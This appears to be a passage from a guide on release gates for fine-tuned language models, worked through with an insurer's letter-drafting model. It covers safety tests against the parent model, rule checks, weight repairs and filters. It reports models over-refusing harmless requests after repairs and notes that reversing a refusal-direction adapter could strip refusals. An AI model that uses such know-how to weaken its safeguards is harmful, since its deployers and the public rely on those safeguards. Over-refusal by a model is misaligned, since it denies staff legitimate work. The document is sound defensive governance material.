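OpenAI is closing this service. The timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations* has three dates:

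- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform can't start.
- Since 2 July 2026, organisations can't train new models if they haven't used a fine-tuned one in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can't train new models either.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. The shutdown date OpenAI set for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, 23 October 2026, has already passed. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run their own tests, to close on 30 November.

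An insurer that fine-tuned its model there can keep using it for a while but will soon be unable to retrain it on new letters. If it moves to an open-weight model, it loses the service's automatic safety test, and the laboratory that published the weights can't replace that test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that publishers of open weights can't control how people deploy them, so their safeguards must take effect before release or remain in the weights. Some publishers test thoroughly before release. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, require people to evaluate every release candidate before it can go out, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and they also test copies with the refusals removed. But they test only their own releases, not the models other people make from them.

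Other publishers recommend safeguards to deployers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) recommends safety tests in the deployer's own language and field, filters on inputs and outputs, and human review of decisions with serious consequences. The deployer still has to turn these recommendations into a procedure that can stop a release.

### A release gate for the insurance model

Suppose the insurer is considering version 1.2 of insurance-support-8b, the model on the sample card, to draft letters for staff to check. It puts its head of operational risk in charge of the release gate, with authority to approve or block the model. The manager who wants the model in service shouldn't have this role. By default, ordinary users of Microsoft's platform can train a model, but only owners can deploy it. The platform also lets owners deploy a model automatically as soon as training succeeds.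 The insurer should leave such an option off, because the model would be deployed before the insurer had tested it.

The owner writes down the limits before anyone runs a test. The limits on differences from the parent model are non-inferiority margins, so the tests must show that any drop in performance from the parent is smaller than these margins.

| Check | Limit set in advance | Result for version 1.2 | Outcome |
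|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Required fields complete; planned use not excluded | Complete; staff will check every draft | Pass |
| Files | Valid signature from the software firm | Valid | Pass |
| Lineage | Weights consistent with the declared parent | Consistent | Pass |
| Harmful requests answered | At most 8%, and at most 3 points above the parent | 98 of 2,000 (4.9%); parent 34 (1.7%) | Fail |
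| Help with insurance fraud | At most 1 point above the parent | Prompts not finished | Fail: not measured |
| Harmless requests refused | At most 3 points above the parent | 72 of 2,000 (3.6%); parent 108 (5.4%) | Pass |
| Accuracy on the insurer's own questions | At least 85% | 460 of 500 (92%) | Pass |

The owner blocks version 1.2 because it answered harmful requests at a rate 3.2 percentage points higher than its parent did. The missing fraud test would also have been enough to block it, because a test that wasn't run counts as a failure. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that trains on problems it proposes itself, uses the same rule. Its software marks any unmeasured check as failed and records the missing measurement as the reason. Without such a rule, a team in a hurry could get a model approved by skipping the hardest test.

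That gate tests ability, not safety, but the insurer could borrow other parts of it. The software writes each release record once and won't overwrite it. It replaces the model in use only if the candidate was compared with that model, so a team can't approve an update based on an outdated comparison. It can also roll back to the release the current one was trained from. An insurer deploying its first model has no earlier release, so if the model fails, staff would write the letters themselves.

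The insurer's record should let somebody else reconstruct the decision. It needs the hashes of the weights and the card, the parent's exact version, the compression format, the prompt template, the system prompt and the sampling settings. It also needs the test prompts, the judge model's error rates, all the results, and the owner's name and decision. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* recommends logging several of these settings during use to help investigate incidents. If a customer complains about a dangerous letter, the insurer can then see which configuration produced it and whether anyone had tested that configuration.

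The owner should also decide in advance which limits allow exceptions. Here, the owner may grant one for over-refusal or accuracy, where failures mainly take up staff time, but must give a reason, a safeguard and an expiry date within 90 days. The owner may not grant one for an invalid signature, an unmeasured check, or the limits on harmful requests and fraud. Otherwise, the owner would waive the most important limits first when a launch was late.

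### Rules written as code

Software can run much of a gate like this one. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail rules:

| Group | Rules | What they check, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | The parent's provider has published a training summary |
| Output monitoring | 5 | Answers don't change with the user's apparent age, income, region or gender |
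| Human oversight | 7 | Staff review enough answers to notice a fall in quality |
| Robustness | 9 | The system withstands attempts to make it misbehave |
| Risk register | 8 | A changed document database triggers a new assessment |
| Logging | 7 | Auditors can search the evidence by article of the Act |

The Act asks for "appropriate" robustness without giving a number, so the company has to declare one:

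- Required pass rate = the higher of (a) the minimum for the field and (b) the rate the provider claimed, minus the largest acceptable drop

If the provider claimed 95%, the company accepts a drop of 3 points, and the minimum is 90%, the system must pass 92% of the tests. The software records all three inputs and their sources, so an auditor can dispute them. Like the insurer's gate, this formula combines an absolute limit with a relative one. But it relies on the provider's claim instead of a new test of the parent, and it doesn't allow for chance.

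Paul and Nandy tried the rules on two company systems that experts had already audited by hand. One was an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day using a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. The experts had found eight problems in 72 hours of work. The rules found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures.

A pre-deployment check that covers only the model would miss one of those problems. The company had rebuilt the chatbot's document database three times in six weeks without a new assessment, and the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. An insurer whose model looks up policy clauses should therefore retest it after rebuilding the database. The audit also found that staff reviewed only 50 answers a day, and that a third of the 42,000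 fine-tuning examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

The other system wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day, and applying the rules again turned up all four problems the experts had found. One was that the texts lacked the machine-readable mark the Act requires to show that AI wrote them.

Twelve matches out of 12 is a good start, but even if the problems were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. Paul and Nandy don't report how many false alarms the rules raised, and they warn that a pass covers only what the rules encode. None of the rules they describe compares a fine-tuned model's refusals with its parent's, so the insurer would have to add a rule for that.

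### Four responses to a failed model

Once the owner has blocked version 1.2, the insurer can repair the model's weights, put a filter around it, give up on it or ask the software firm to retrain it. The choice depends partly on what the insurer has access to. Only the firm can repeat the fine-tuning, because no one else holds the letters. Anyone with the model's weights and suitable reference models can attempt a repair, and anyone who runs the model can add a filter.

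Seth and colleagues compared several repairs on the models they had fine-tuned with SafeTune. The quickest was task arithmetic. It needs a copy of the parent that has had extra safety training, and uses the difference between that copy and the parent:

- Repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained parent − parent)

The number α sets the strength of the repair. The calculation takes seconds and doesn't train the fine-tuned model any further. Another method, SafeGrad, repeats the fine-tuning but removes the part of each weight adjustment that conflicts with safety. A third, unlearning, trains the finished model not to produce a set of harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

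| Model and training data | Parent | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic was the best method for the model that had lost least, but the slower methods did better on the others, where they raised refusals above the parent's level. Those extra refusals may not be an improvement, because the figures don't cover over-refusal. Each result also comes from a single run.

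Other methods did much worse. A repair called SCRUB reduced one model's score on school maths to zero. Seven ways of making fine-tuning safer, including one that works through the training data, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and didn't carry over from one model family to another. The software firm's simplest remedy is to add examples of refusals to its letters, but these results suggest it shouldn't assume this will be enough.

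### Strengthening the refusal direction

Han and Takahashi, whose audit of public models appeared earlier, designed a repair that needs no training at all. Their Safety Direction Adapter uses the same idea as the methods that remove refusals, but in reverse. They give the instruct parent harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activity just before it answers. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, v. They then change certain weight matrices, W, in each layer:

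- Change in weights = λ × v(vᵀW)

The term v(vᵀW) is the part of the matrix's output that lies along v. The repair uses λ = 0.2 for the small models, which makes that part 20% stronger and leaves the rest unchanged. Finding the directions takes a minute or two for a small model, and the same adapter works for every derivative of that parent. The table shows the average change in score after the repair, where a minus sign means worse.

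| Group | Safety | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, eight models | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, four models | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four models | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, four models | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The small Llama models gained more safety on average than they had lost in fine-tuning. But three of the eight got worse, with the average of all four scores falling by 1.1 to 2.0 points. One of these three improved slightly instead with a different set of harmless prompts for finding the direction.

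On the small Qwen models, the result depended heavily on the version of the repair. A stronger version, which used a single direction for every layer, raised the safety score by 12.2 points and the cyber misuse score by 26.8. It also cut the score for accepting harmless requests from 26.3 to 4.6 out of 100, so the models refused nearly everything that sounded alarming.

Han and Takahashi also tried two existing methods on the small Llama models. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, gained 5.8 points on safety but lost 13.8 on accepting harmless requests. RESTA, a form of task arithmetic, gained 5.9 points on safety and 1.6 on accepting harmless requests. RESTA's average over the four scores matched the new adapter's, so an insurer that worries about over-refusal might prefer RESTA.

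The size of these gains is uncertain, partly because it depends on the choice of judge model. Some labels changed even though the answers before and after the repair began almost identically. The researchers also took the prompts for finding the direction and for testing from the same benchmarks, which probably makes the repair look more effective than it is. They advise deployers to measure its effect before any high-risk release. They also plan to control access to the adapters, because anyone with an adapter could weaken refusals by reversing its sign.

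### Filters and rejection

A filter blocks some of a model's answers without changing the model. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small models, screens each answer for banned content and for harmful meaning that fixed rules might miss. It also generates several versions of the answer to see whether they agree, and compares the answer with any documents the system has looked up. If an answer fails, the user gets a safe replacement. Generating the extra versions adds computation to every reply.

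Filters work best on obvious harm. In Paul and Nandy's marketing case, the company's filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims, in a test with 150 prompts designed to produce true but deceptive statements. An insurer has to worry about that sort of error, such as a letter implying cover the policy doesn't provide. A filter is therefore useful as added protection for a model that has passed the gate, but having one is a poor reason to accept a model that has failed.

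Rejecting the model may be less of a loss than it seems. The parent answered fewer harmful requests in the comparison, so the insurer could use the parent with a system prompt describing the style of letter it wants. It would still have to check how accurately the parent answers the insurer's own questions. If the parent does almost as well as version 1.2, the insurer doesn't need the fine-tuned model.

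### Testing the repaired model

A repaired model has new weights, so none of the old test results apply to it. A repair can also make the model worse. In the SafeTune experiments, Seth and colleagues tried to repair a clinical assistant with task arithmetic. At full strength, the method lowered the assistant's refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 13.5% and its score on medical exam questions from 50.6% to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and left the exam score almost unchanged. The best repair they tried, SafeMerge, adjusts the weights layer by layer. It matched that refusal rate, with an exam score of 53.1%, and took about four seconds.

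A retest also has to cover the harm that matters in the product. The researchers repaired the credit-risk assistant's weights and then steered its internal activity as it ran. After both changes, the assistant refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, compared with 91.5% before fine-tuning, so it would have looked safer than the original on a general benchmark. But on prompts about discrimination in lending, 83% of its answers still gave discriminatory reasons, compared with 67% for the original model.

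Seth and colleagues' guide to choosing a repair is based on models they fine-tuned themselves, and they don't know whether it works for a model with an unknown history, like the insurer's. Their licence also prohibits commercial use of the library without a separate agreement.

In the running example, the software firm retrains the model with examples of refusals and sends the insurer version 1.3. The insurer repeats every check, with new prompts for the comparison. This time the fraud prompts are ready. The card, files and lineage pass, and the model answers 91% of the insurer's own questions correctly. The other results are:

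| Check | Parent | Version 1.3 | Difference (upper bound) | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 36 of 2,000 | 62 of 2,000 | 1.3 points (1.9) | 3 | Pass |
| Help with insurance fraud | 6 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 | 0.2 points (0.7) | 1 | Pass |
| Harmless requests refused | 110 of 2,000 | 190 of 2,000 | 4.0 points (5.0) | 3 | Fail |

The retraining restored many of the refusals but also made the model too cautious. Over-refusal is one of the two failures for which the owner may grant an exception, and she grants one for 90 days because staff see every draft and can write the letter themselves when the model declines. She records her reason, the expiry date and the firm's promise to deliver a less cautious version, which must go through the whole gate again.
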